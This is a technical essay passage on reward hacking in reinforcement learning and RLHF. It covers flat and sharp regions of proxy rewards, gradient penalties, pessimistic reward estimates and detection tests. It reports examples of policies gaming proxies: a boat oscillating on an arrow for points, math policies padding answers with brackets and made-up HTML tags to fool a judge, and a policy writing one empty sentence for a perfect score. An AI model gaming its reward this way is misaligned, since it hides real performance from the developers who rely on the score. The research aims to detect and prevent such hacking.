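Some of this trend follows from the number of weights and the number of outputs the loss fixes. The loss fixes one output per category on each of 512 images, for a total of 3,584 outputs with 7 categories and 51,200 with 100. Each fixed output can remove at most one flat direction. With 100 categories, the narrowest network has 81,748 weights, so at least 37% of its directions must be flat whatever it has learned. The widest has 2.7 million weights, so at least 98% must be flat. Fixing the outputs on more images would lower both minimums.

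For policies, an even larger share of directions is flat, because return is a single number. A toy boat race has 15,683 flat directions, far too many to treat each one as an exploit.

### What the search can miss

The method keeps the network's behaviour fixed only on the inputs it samples, and how closely it does so depends on what it preserves. Huang and colleagues compared two walks on an image classifier that changed its internal representations by the same amount. Holding every output fixed on 512 images preserved 99.6% of the network's predictions on those images. Holding only the average loss fixed preserved 83%, because errors on some images could offset gains on others. A walk that preserves average return can likewise make the policy worse in some situations and better in others. If the recorded episodes never include some situation, the walk can also change the policy there without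 affecting the measured return.

The search is also limited to the region connected to one trained network, so finding no exploit there does not rule out exploits elsewhere. The boat race policies had 15,749 weights each, and the largest network in the experiments was a vision model with 86 million. None of the networks was a language model. For a vision model with 22 million weights, one step took about a minute on a current data-centre processor. If the time per step grows in proportion to the number of weights, a language model with 7 billion would need about five hours per step on the same hardware, or nearly four weeks for a walk of 120 steps.

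### What could move a policy there

These walks show that a policy can reach an exploit without losing proxy reward. But where the reward is flat, the reward does not push the policy towards the exploit, so something else has to move the policy.

Random error in the gradient could change behaviour while the reward stays the same. Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of episodes, so luck elsewhere in an episode can make stepping back from an arrow look better than going forward. Suppose the probability of going forward is p = σ(θ). A forward move in an episode that scored w above average raises θ in proportion to w(1 − p), and a backward move lowers it in proportion to wp. If w is unrelated to the choice, these changes average to zero, but their typical size is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and about 0.1 when p is 0.99. A policy that almost always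 races or almost always oscillates would therefore drift slowly. No published experiment seems to isolate this effect in reward hacking.

The evidence for exploration is better. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the boat race into text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the proxy reward. Before training, the models scored badly on both the proxy and the true reward. Afterwards, models of every size moved back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of proxy reward and close to zero true reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model not trained on the game in this experiment, raced properly and averaged 24 on the proxy and 48 on the true reward.

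Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, because the models found the oscillation at once and never tried a full lap. That is plausible, since oscillating takes two correct choices and a lap takes eight. They also tried an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping several moves probable. A weight of 0.01 made no difference in the boat race, and a weight of 0.1 made the models' output incoherent. They conclude that standard exploration methods don't fix the failure. But the tie in proxy reward suggests a simpler explanation, which is that training on the proxy would not have favoured laps even if a model had found them.

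The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this argument to programming tasks, where a sound solution and a hack that merely passes the tests can earn the same reward. On this view, training reinforces whichever one the policy happens to try. The post calls the existing evidence "suggestive rather than decisive". Such exploration also explains which habit a policy picks up first, while moving towards either one still increases the proxy reward, but it doesn't show that a policy that already races would stop racing.

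Even a weak second objective can change a policy that is already behaving well if the change doesn't affect the proxy reward. The steering in the boat race walks is one example, and an entropy bonus could be another. At an arrow, the bonus favours equal chances of going forward and back, and the proxy reward is the same either way, so the bonus on its own would bring p down from near 1 to one half. The boat would lose half its true reward but no proxy reward. A KL penalty favours the original probabilities, so it would instead help keep a policy racing if it started out that way.

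Some evidence suggests that this also happens without computing a Hessian. On the memory task, Huang and colleagues ran ordinary training with an added penalty for resembling the original network. The network performed poorly for part of the first 20 steps, then settled into a different solution that did the task well. The penalty was enough to change the solution, though the network ended up less different from the original than one produced by a flat walk at the same task loss.

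Further training on the same objective seems to change little. Huang and colleagues took networks reached by flat walks and trained them on the memory task for another 8,000 steps. The weights moved only a short way, and the networks kept the unusual features that the steering had given them. They don't report the equivalent test for the boat race, which would mean continuing to train racing policies on the proxy.

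If policies behave like the memory network, an exploit reached along a level stretch would also persist, because the proxy wouldn't push the policy back towards racing. Removing the exploit would require changing the reward. Leike and colleagues trace the loophole to the boat keeping its reward when it undoes its progress. If backing off an arrow lost the boat the 3 points it had earned by entering, each back-and-forth would lose 2 points, while two moves of racing would still gain 1. The proxy would then increase towards racing at every value of p.

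## Whether exploits sit on sharp peaks instead

Ackermann and colleagues think exploits tend to be narrow peaks of the proxy reward, so a policy on a broad peak is more likely to be doing the intended task. For example, a wrong answer that gets full marks from a judge because of an odd arrangement of brackets may lose them all if the brackets move, while a clear explanation is still clear after a few words change. If most exploits are like that, training could avoid them without anyone having to identify them first, by preferring policies whose reward stays high under small changes.

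### An early test with one word

The 2024 forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* describes an early test of this idea. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward model fitted to human choices. The post argues that using a few words more often shouldn't transform the quality of a text, so a policy that gains a lot of reward that way has probably found a flaw. At each position, the method estimates how much more reward the policy's most probable token (a word or part of one) earns than a randomly drawn token. If the advantage is unusually large, the update makes that token less likely.

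The author trained 50 small language models (GPT-2) with this method and 50 without it. The proxy scored how positive a text sounded, from about −0.5 to 0.5, but gave 1 to any text containing the word "Nietzsche". The word appeared in 85% of texts from the models trained without the method and 26% of texts from those trained with it. The two groups did equally well on the positivity score alone. As a commenter pointed out, the method penalises one token at a time and the exploit was a single token, so the test suited the method.

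The author also compared policies trained with and without a bonus for every "Nietzsche", moving their weights along the Hessian eigenvector with the most curvature. For small moves the two groups looked much alike, so the Hessian at the trained policy would have been a poor way to detect the hacking. Larger moves showed that the hacking policies were on tall peaks and the others on low hills, and the contrast was clearest when only the last layer moved. Some of this difference may come from scale, because the bonus reward had no upper limit and curvature grows in proportion to a reward's range.

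### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues make the case in three steps. The first concerns a penalty on the size of the gradient, known as gradient regularisation. The policy maximises

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's weights, J for its average proxy reward and γ for the strength of the penalty. At the exact top of a peak the slope is zero, however sharp the peak is. But training takes noisy steps of finite size, so it usually stops a little to one side. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, a curvature of −1 gives a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of −100 gives a slope of 10. The squared slope is 10,000 times larger on the sharp peak, so the penalty pushes the policy towards broad ones.

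To apply the penalty, the training program computes the gradient g, moves the weights a small distance along g, and computes the gradient again. The change in gradient divided by the size of the move approximates Hg, the Hessian times the gradient. The correction therefore depends on curvature in the uphill direction, although the program never builds the Hessian.

The second step goes from weights to replies. Suppose a reply is a point in a continuous space, and the policy produces it by adding normally distributed noise Z to a mean. Call two replies to the same prompt a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than K. If P is the chance that two independent replies form a sharp pair, then

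P ≤ 2 · Pr(‖Z‖ > r), where r = (K/δ − G)/B

Here B is an upper limit on the proxy's curvature, and G is an upper limit on its slope at the mean reply. Suppose one number describes each reply, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, K = 2, δ = 0.5 and B = 2. If G = 1.5, then r = 1.25 and at most 2.5% of pairs are sharp. If G = 2.5, at most 27% are sharp.

Flatness is used to limit the slope, G, because a reward that drops little when the mean reply moves can't be steep there. But with a single prompt, the slope of the average reward at an exact maximum is zero whether the peak is broad or narrow, so flatness adds nothing to the limit on G. The limit on curvature, B, is an assumption about the proxy.

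For the third step, assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that two replies within δ differ in true reward by at most Lδ. A proxy that puts a gap of more than K between them must then be wrong if K is larger than Lδ. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

The excess loss is the proxy's average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of the policy's own replies, minus the true reward's average loss on the same pairs. As before, σ turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference.

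Suppose K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1. In a sharp pair, the true chance that people prefer one reply is between 38% and 62%, while the proxy predicts more than 88% or less than 12%. The prediction is off by at least 0.258, which adds at least 2 × 0.258², or about 0.133, to the expected loss on that pair. One pair in ten is sharp, so the excess loss averaged over all pairs is at least 0.013. This is small compared with 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% for every pair.

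The inequality gives only a lower bound on excess loss. Sharp pairs guarantee proxy errors, but without them the bound is zero. Excess loss can't be negative, so a bound of zero rules nothing out, and a smooth proxy can still be badly wrong.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly, because these models choose discrete tokens and there is no natural measure of distance between replies. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using a model's internal representations. They concede that the true reward may not be smooth in reasoning tasks, where changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In those tasks, the proxy could be correct to give very different rewards to two similar replies.

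### Experiments with language models

The argument therefore depends heavily on the experiments. In the first, Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy with a billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using a larger reward model as the true reward. They used a KL penalty, but every 200 steps they replaced the starting policy in the penalty with the current one, which is called a reference reset. After each reset, the proxy reward climbed quickly and the gradient norm spiked. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell, along with the proxy's loss on the policy's latest replies and the policy's sharpness. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in proxy reward among 32 random changes to the weights. The theory predicts this pattern, although the raw loss also depends on how hard each pair is to rank.

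The policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty. Two of the three other policies also improved, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and the third stayed at about 82%.

In theory, a reset shouldn't achieve anything that a weaker penalty couldn't. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of a reply with proxy reward r by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), so k stages have the same effect as one long run with β/k. In the experiment, a run with resets and a run with a weaker penalty reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise of ordinary training, which tends to move weights towards flatter regions late in each stage. But resets also keep the policy near the good region that the previous stage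 found, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

The explicit gradient penalty is a cleaner test. On an instruction-following task, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training comparisons and also judged the final outputs. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons after training with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. For smaller policies, the gradient penalty led by only one or two percentage points. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process with three reward models of different accuracy, the gradient penalty performed best with the two less accurate models and slightly worse than resets with the most accurate one.

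They then used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with policies from the Qwen 2.5 family. In some runs, a fixed rule checked the final answer. In others, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model received the correct answer and scored the policy's work from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
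|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge runs are the best evidence for the sharp-peak view. Without a penalty, the policies learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores while accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. With the gradient penalty, accuracy kept improving.

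The rule-based runs are less clearly about exploits. The rule gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting, so a policy that concentrated on formatting was following a badly weighted reward. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy on the hardest group without a penalty rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With the gradient penalty, it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call this neglect of hard problems a form of reward hacking, which is a loose use of the term.

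The size of these gains is uncertain because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics runs, and the 1.5B results come from single runs. Their best version of the method also departs from its derivation, which calls for drawing new replies after moving the weights and before computing the second gradient. The program reuses the old replies instead. In a summarisation test with one run per setting, drawing new replies gave a win rate of 53.0% at best, and reusing old ones gave 58.4%. They attribute the lower rate to the extra noise from resampling.

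Image generators show a similar pattern. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, define sharpness as the drop in proxy reward when an image changes slightly in the worst direction. While they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model, scores from two others tended to be lower when sharpness was higher, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. They then trained on the lowest reward near each image instead of the image's own reward. With one of their fine-tuning methods, this raised the score used in training from 24.9 to 32.0 and raised both other scores too. They acknowledge that reward models score images imperfectly and that their check with 17 human evaluators was small.

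For small changes, Kim and Sim's measure is close to the slope times the size of the change. It therefore reflects steepness more than curvature, and a reward for padding can be steep without being curved. Some of the disagreement between the sharp-peak view and the flatness conjecture arises because "flat" can mean either not steep or not curved.

### Exploits that survive small changes

Deng and colleagues tested gradient regularisation on a 3-billion-parameter policy, using mathematics prompts that contained a loophole. After one pass through the training data, the true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training, 0.39 with the gradient penalty and 0.44 with sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method that guards against the worst nearby weights. After two passes it was zero for all three, so the penalties delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. The study is preliminary, and the two penalties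 were baselines for the team's own method, which kept the true reward above 0.5. Still, the penalties' failure is what we would expect if a loophole that works reliably on every prompt doesn't need a narrow peak.

More direct evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions when added to them. For one reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, the tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on eight training solutions and from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight others. Tiwari and colleagues describe the result as "wide, exploitable peaks" because the volume under the reward surface around these tokens was 2.2 times the volume around random ones. But volume depends on both height and width, so a tall, narrow peak can have more volume than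 a low, broad one. For another reward model, the search lowered the score, yet the volume around the tokens it found was the largest of all.

Their rewording test is more informative. They trained a policy on the 1.5-billion-parameter reward model until the score on unseen problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641, while accuracy on the training problems never got above 4%. They then reworded the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The score dropped to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on the exact wording. Because so few of the policy's answers were right, most of the remaining 57% was probably unearned too, which suggests that the policy had learned an exploit with both a narrow part and a broad part.

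A different reward model penalized solutions for their worst step. The policy trained on it learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned a perfect score without solving anything. A sentence with no mathematics contains no mathematical errors, so many other such sentences would presumably have scored as well.

### Whether capable policies find broader exploits

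In the comments on *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, one reader compared honest work and cheating on a mathematics test. Tiredness might lower an honest student's score from 80% to 60%, but a tired cheater may get caught and score 0% instead of 100%, which makes cheating the sharp policy. Cheating is no longer sharp for a student who far outclasses the teacher, because that student can cheat clumsily and still recover.

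The post's author objected that the gap between the reward and the true objective has the same shape whichever policy is being trained. The commenter replied with the analogy of a pilot landing on an aircraft carrier. A pilot who needs ten seconds to react will crash after any late mistake, while one who reacts in a tenth of a second can recover from one. The commenter added that even if 99% of exploits were sharp, a policy that searched more widely would be more likely to find one that wasn't.

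Both points can be right, because they concern different functions. A small slip is less likely to ruin the outcome when the policy is more skilled, even though the reward for each outcome stays the same. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and the policy has a 5% chance of slipping at each one. If any slip is fatal, the exploit succeeds 60% of the time, and doubling the slip rate cuts that to 35%. If the policy can recover from nine slips in ten, the same doubling only cuts success from 95% to 90%. The ability to recover makes the exploit much flatter over the policy's weights without changing the reward.

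Another commenter predicted that a strong preference for robustness would produce either an unintelligent but very robust policy or, where the reward encourages tampering, "wireheading with error-correction". Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal itself. No experiment described here tests whether exploits get broader as policies become more capable. The judge runs provide little evidence on this question because their policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

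### A narrow peak in the toy reward

The example with tone, figures and length has no sharp exploit. We can add one with a coordinate u for how unusual a reply's formatting is. Both rewards lose 0.1u², but the proxy also has a narrow false peak at u = 4:

proxy = −x² + 0.5z − 0.1u² + 3e^(−50(u − 4)²)

true = −x² − y² + 0.5z − 0.1z² − 0.1u²

With the other coordinates at zero, the proxy at u = 4 is 1.4 and the true reward is −1.6. At u = 4.2 the proxy falls to −1.36. These two replies form a sharp pair. The proxy predicts that 94% of people would prefer the reply at u = 4, but 54% actually would.

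The curvature at the false peak is about −300. At the origin, the extra term contributes less than 10⁻³⁴⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Both Hessians have the entry −0.2 for u at the origin, so u isn't a flat direction of the proxy, and the difference between the Hessians doesn't reveal the exploit either. The original and corrected forms of the conjecture both miss this exploit.

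Small uphill steps from the origin would not reach the peak, because the proxy slopes back towards u = 0 for most of the way. A policy can still reach it by chance, since it learns from sampled replies. If u varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 1, about one reply in 36,000 falls within 0.1 of the peak. Such a reply scores above average, so the update makes similar replies more likely.

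To benefit from the peak, the policy also has to be precise. If its replies scatter around u = 4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the proxy averages about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is about −1, and the policy would do better at the origin. So greater skill may also let a policy exploit narrow peaks that a less precise one couldn't.

The remedies for sharp peaks don't fix the other two exploits. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested averaging the reward over small random edits to the text. Averaging over shifts in u with a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the false peak from 3 to about 0.6. The same averaging along z leaves 0.5z unchanged, and there is no variation along y to average out. If the policy's weights were these coordinates, a gradient penalty would also fail, because the slopes along z and y are constant.

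Ackermann and colleagues do not claim to show that their method avoids flat but incorrect regions. They warn that if the proxy has a flat false maximum, the method could even cause reward hacking, and the gradient norm would be misleading. They had not seen this happen and knew of no such proxy. The boat race that Huang and colleagues used has a flat false maximum, at least on a small scale, because oscillating scores the same as racing.

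### What detection requires

A developer can look for sharp exploits without human labels if small changes to a reply shouldn't matter to the task. Rewording a reply or moving its brackets, then scoring it again, shows whether a gain in reward depends on the reply's exact form. A sudden rise in the gradient norm is another warning sign. Both methods work only once the policy has found the peak. To find it earlier, the developer has to search far from the policy's usual replies, either by drawing large samples or by using an attack like the one by Tiwari and colleagues. For mathematics and code, where one character can matter, rewording tests need to leave the answer unchanged.

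A rewording test doesn't catch padding, because a long answer is still long after it is reworded. To expose padding, the developer needs people to compare replies much longer than any the policy has written so far.

Rewording a reply doesn't reveal wrong figures either, and the proxy is flat there, so its slope can't be used to detect them. Here the null space is useful as a list of directions along which people should compare replies.

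## Directions that the preference data leave undetermined

Developers can list the directions that the preference data leave undetermined by using the loss they minimise when fitting the reward model. This loss is flat along any weight that the comparisons leave undetermined, so any change in a reply's score that depends on that weight is a guess. The flatness conjecture comes closest to a theorem here, at least for a reward that is linear in its features.

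### The curvature of the comparison loss

Let h be the list of a reply's features and w the list of weights, so that r = w·h. For one comparison, let u be the features of the preferred reply minus those of the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the loss is −log σ(w·u), and its gradient over the weights is −(1 − σ(w·u))u. Differentiating again and adding up the comparisons gives

H = Σ σ′(w·u) uuᵀ, where σ′ = σ(1 − σ)

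*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives the same matrix, divided by the number of comparisons. The curvature along a direction v is the sum of σ′(w·u)(u·v)² over the feature differences u in the data. Since σ′ is never zero, the curvature is zero exactly when v is orthogonal to every u. Swapping the winner and loser of a pair leaves its term unchanged, so developers can work out which directions a set of pairs will cover before anyone labels them.

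The factor σ′ measures how much information one comparison gives. It is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and about 0.007 when they differ by 5. It is smaller in the second case because people choose the better reply almost every time, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap.

Suppose the data contain 4,000 evenly matched pairs that differ by one unit in feature 1 alone, and 4 that differ by one unit in feature 2 alone. The eigenvalues of H are 4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000 and 4 × 0.25 = 1. The standard error of each fitted weight is roughly one over the square root of its eigenvalue, or 0.03 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. If a policy's replies change by five units, the standard error of the predicted change in reward is about 0.16 if the change is along feature 1 and about 5 if it is along feature 2. For a general change d, the standard error is √(dᵀH⁻¹d).

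With only four comparisons, this approximation is rough. If feature 2 has no effect on people's choices, the four choices split evenly with probability 3/8, which gives a weight of zero. They split three to one with probability 1/2, which gives a weight of 1.1 or −1.1. With probability 1/8 all four agree, and the loss then keeps falling as the weight grows in magnitude, so the weight stays finite only if the weights are limited. With no comparisons, the gradient has no component along feature 2, and plain gradient descent on w leaves that weight at its starting value, which is often random.

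A flat direction can also mix several features. Suppose that in 4,000 evenly matched pairs, the longer reply is always 100 words longer and has one more correct fact. If length is measured in hundreds of words, every difference in (length, facts) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the eigenvalues are 2,000 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, −1), which shifts credit between length and facts. The data determine the combined value of a hundred words and a fact, but not the value of each. Padding adds words without facts, so its score depends on how the fitting procedure divided the credit.

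### How optimisation selects for error

Before optimisation, these errors are harmless on average, since the reward model is as likely to underrate a reply as to overrate it. Training, however, moves the policy in whichever direction raises its proxy reward. Suppose the true weight on feature 2 is zero and the fitted weight is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that can move five units either way will move up if the fitted weight is positive and down if it is negative, so its proxy reward rises by about 4 on average while its true reward does not change.

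The problem gets worse as the number of undetermined features grows. Suppose the true reward equals feature 1, which has a fitted weight of exactly 1. Another 100 features have no effect on the true reward but have random fitted weights like the one above. The vector of those 100 errors has a length of about 10. A policy that can move five units in any direction follows the fitted weights and raises the proxy by about 50. Only about half a unit of that movement is along feature 1, so the true reward rises by about 0.5, whereas moving all five units along feature 1 would have raised it by 5.

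The true reward falls only if people dislike large departures in the other features. If this dislike subtracts 0.1 times the squared distance from the true reward, the same move loses about 2.5 and gains 0.5. The proxy lacks this curvature, as it did for wrong figures in the earlier example. Here, fitting error also gives the proxy a slope, and training pushes the policy along that slope.

### Pessimism and coverage

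Zhu and colleagues prove that maximising the fitted reward can fail no matter how many comparisons people make. Their example has four replies and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Reply A has both features, B has only the first, C has neither and D has only the second, so the true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1.

All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between B and C, gives evidence about the first feature. C is better by 1, but people still choose B with probability 0.27. If they choose B, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward picks A or B instead of D, losing at least 1. More comparisons of A with B cannot correct this. Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n, and multiplying the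 probability by the loss here gives about 0.27 or more.

Their remedy is to maximise a lower estimate of the reward:

fitted reward − c · √(dᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹d)

Here d is the policy's average features minus those of a reference reply. Σ is the average of uuᵀ over the comparisons, which is the Hessian divided by n with the σ′ factors left out. The small constant λ keeps the inverse finite. With a suitable choice of λ, c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

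If C is the reference and λ is close to zero, the square root is about 1 for D and about 100 for A and B when n is 10,000. As n grows, the penalty on D shrinks towards zero while the penalty on A and B stays about the same. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss is then at most a constant divided by √n.

This guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the direction from the reference to the best policy well enough that the square root stays bounded, but they can leave other directions uncovered. If they cover the best policy poorly, the same bound still holds relative to any other policy they cover well. Pessimism therefore gives up some possible improvements to protect against fitting error.

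The same matrix shows which comparisons to collect next. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover least. In the example with 4,000 and 4 comparisons, 96 more on feature 2 would raise its eigenvalue to 25 and cut the error of a five-unit move from 5 to 1. Another 96 on feature 1 would make almost no difference.

The proofs assume that the features are fixed and the true reward is linear in them. When the reward is nonlinear in its weights, the error bound has a term that more data does not remove. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not be able to apply the method directly to neural networks, and present the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a practical form of pessimism. But this penalty does not depend on which features the comparisons covered, so it is the same for a move along feature 1 as for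 an equally improbable move along feature 2. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty at a given distance from the starting policy.

### Replies whose scores are easy to reverse

A more recent method applies pessimism to each reply separately. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that a reply's advantage, its score minus the average for the same prompt, decides whether training makes it more or less likely. They ask how much the reward model's final-layer weights would have to change to reverse the sign of that advantage. If h̄ is the average feature list of the replies to that prompt, the answer is

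Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two replies both have an advantage of 2, but one is 4 units from the average in feature space and the other is 20. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. If ε is 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training makes the first reply more likely and the second less likely, even though the reward model scored both above average. The program sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction of replies gets a negative multiplier.

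Ono and colleagues tested this on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks. They used a larger model's judgements as the true reward, measuring how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. AdvPO, an earlier method, also uses the reward model's final-layer features, but builds a matrix from the comparison data to estimate where the reward model's estimates are uncertain.

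| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

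On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both policies worse than they started, and SignCert-PO prevented this. Its lead is small for the 3-billion-parameter policies, and some of the AdvPO results come from single runs. On summaries with Qwen 1.5B, a method that changes how developers train the reward model did better than both SignCert-PO and AdvPO, at 78.3%. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the win rate under the true reward, which a developer could not do in practice. SignCert-PO did not stop the true reward from collapsing when the KL penalty was very weak.

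The method's advantage over ordinary training was largest when the reward model had learned from 116,000 comparisons and shrank as that number grew, as we would expect if the method guards against errors from scarce data. However, it does not use the flat directions of the loss, because it treats weight changes of a given size as equally plausible in every direction.

Suppose two replies each have an advantage of 1 and lie five units from the average, the first along the feature with an eigenvalue of 1,000 and the second along the feature with an eigenvalue of 1. SignCert-PO gives both a Δ of 0.2. Ono and colleagues show in an appendix that using the Hessian instead would divide each advantage by its standard error, as above, which gives 6.3 for the first reply and 0.2 for the second. A reversed sign is then extremely unlikely for the first reply and has a probability of about 42% for the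 second. Computing the Hessian requires the original comparisons, and SignCert-PO avoids using them so that it can work with reward models from other developers.

SignCert-PO did better in all six settings than AdvPO, which does use the comparison data, and this counts slightly against the conjecture. But AdvPO also applies its pessimism differently, through one worst-case reward for all replies. Testing SignCert-PO with the Hessian in place of equal uncertainty would show how much it helps to account for the flat directions.

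### Worst-case rewards that fit a correlation

Pessimism is also possible without a list of features. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, is some r above zero. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic example, average speed is a correlated proxy because higher speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. A policy hacks this proxy if the resulting traffic earns a lower true reward than typical human driving.

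A correlation leaves much of the true reward open. If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then

true = r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · remainder

where the remainder can be any reward with the same mean and standard deviation that has no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for the worst possible remainder. The objective becomes

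r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here P is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference policy's visits, where r is the policy's visit count for a state and action divided by the reference policy's. The difference χ² − P² measures the part of the change in behaviour that does not contribute to the proxy reward.

With r = 0.4 and P = 1, a policy that changes only in ways that raise the proxy has χ² = 1 and a guaranteed gain of 0.4. If it also changes in other ways, so that χ² = 1.25, the guaranteed gain drops to −0.06. With r = 0.9, the same policy's guaranteed gain would be about 0.68. Laidlaw and colleagues' method instead penalises √χ² as a whole, including the change that raises the proxy.

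Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and tomato watering. They also compared them on a language task, where a model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward and a model with 8 billion provided the true reward. Their method scored better on worst-case reward and was competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is weak evidence, because their method directly maximises worst-case reward.

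They also scored the trained traffic and pandemic policies against 1,000 random sets of feature weights that fitted a given correlation. Over a wide range of correlations, their policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance. This is a better test, but it covers only features that were already listed.

The guarantee applies only while the policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy visits at least occasionally. Outside that range, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the worst case is unbounded, and a policy could find an entirely new exploit. Some trained policies did leave the range. Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case scores and reported separately how often the policies visited states and actions outside it. They had to choose r themselves, and they know of no principled way to do so.

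### Directions that no comparison could settle

Some flat directions of the loss cannot lead to exploits. Suppose one feature is the length of the prompt. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the feature never differs between them and the preference data cannot determine its weight. But the policy cannot change the prompt, and adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't affect which one is best.

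This suggests that a flat direction v is harmless if u·v is zero for every pair of replies that the policy could write to the same prompt. If u·v is zero only for the pairs in the data, new comparisons would determine the reward along v, but until they are collected, a policy can exploit the error. The reference reply in Zhu and colleagues' formula similarly excludes features that are the same in every reply, which could otherwise make the penalty enormous.

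In tasks with many steps, the harmless directions are less obvious. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited data would leave undetermined. One example is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and one state has Φ = 10 while all others have 0, entering that state adds 9 to the reward. Leaving it on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel.

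Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of whole episodes, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, determine the reward function except for potential shaping with the same value of Φ at every starting state and the reward for steps that no episode can reach. Neither affects which policy is best in the environment where the episodes take place.

A language model that writes one reply per prompt can in principle produce nearly any string, however improbable. Unlimited comparisons would therefore determine the scores of even padded and oddly bracketed replies, up to a constant for each prompt. More data could thus settle the undetermined directions that matter for exploits, provided people's choices follow the formula with the true reward in it.

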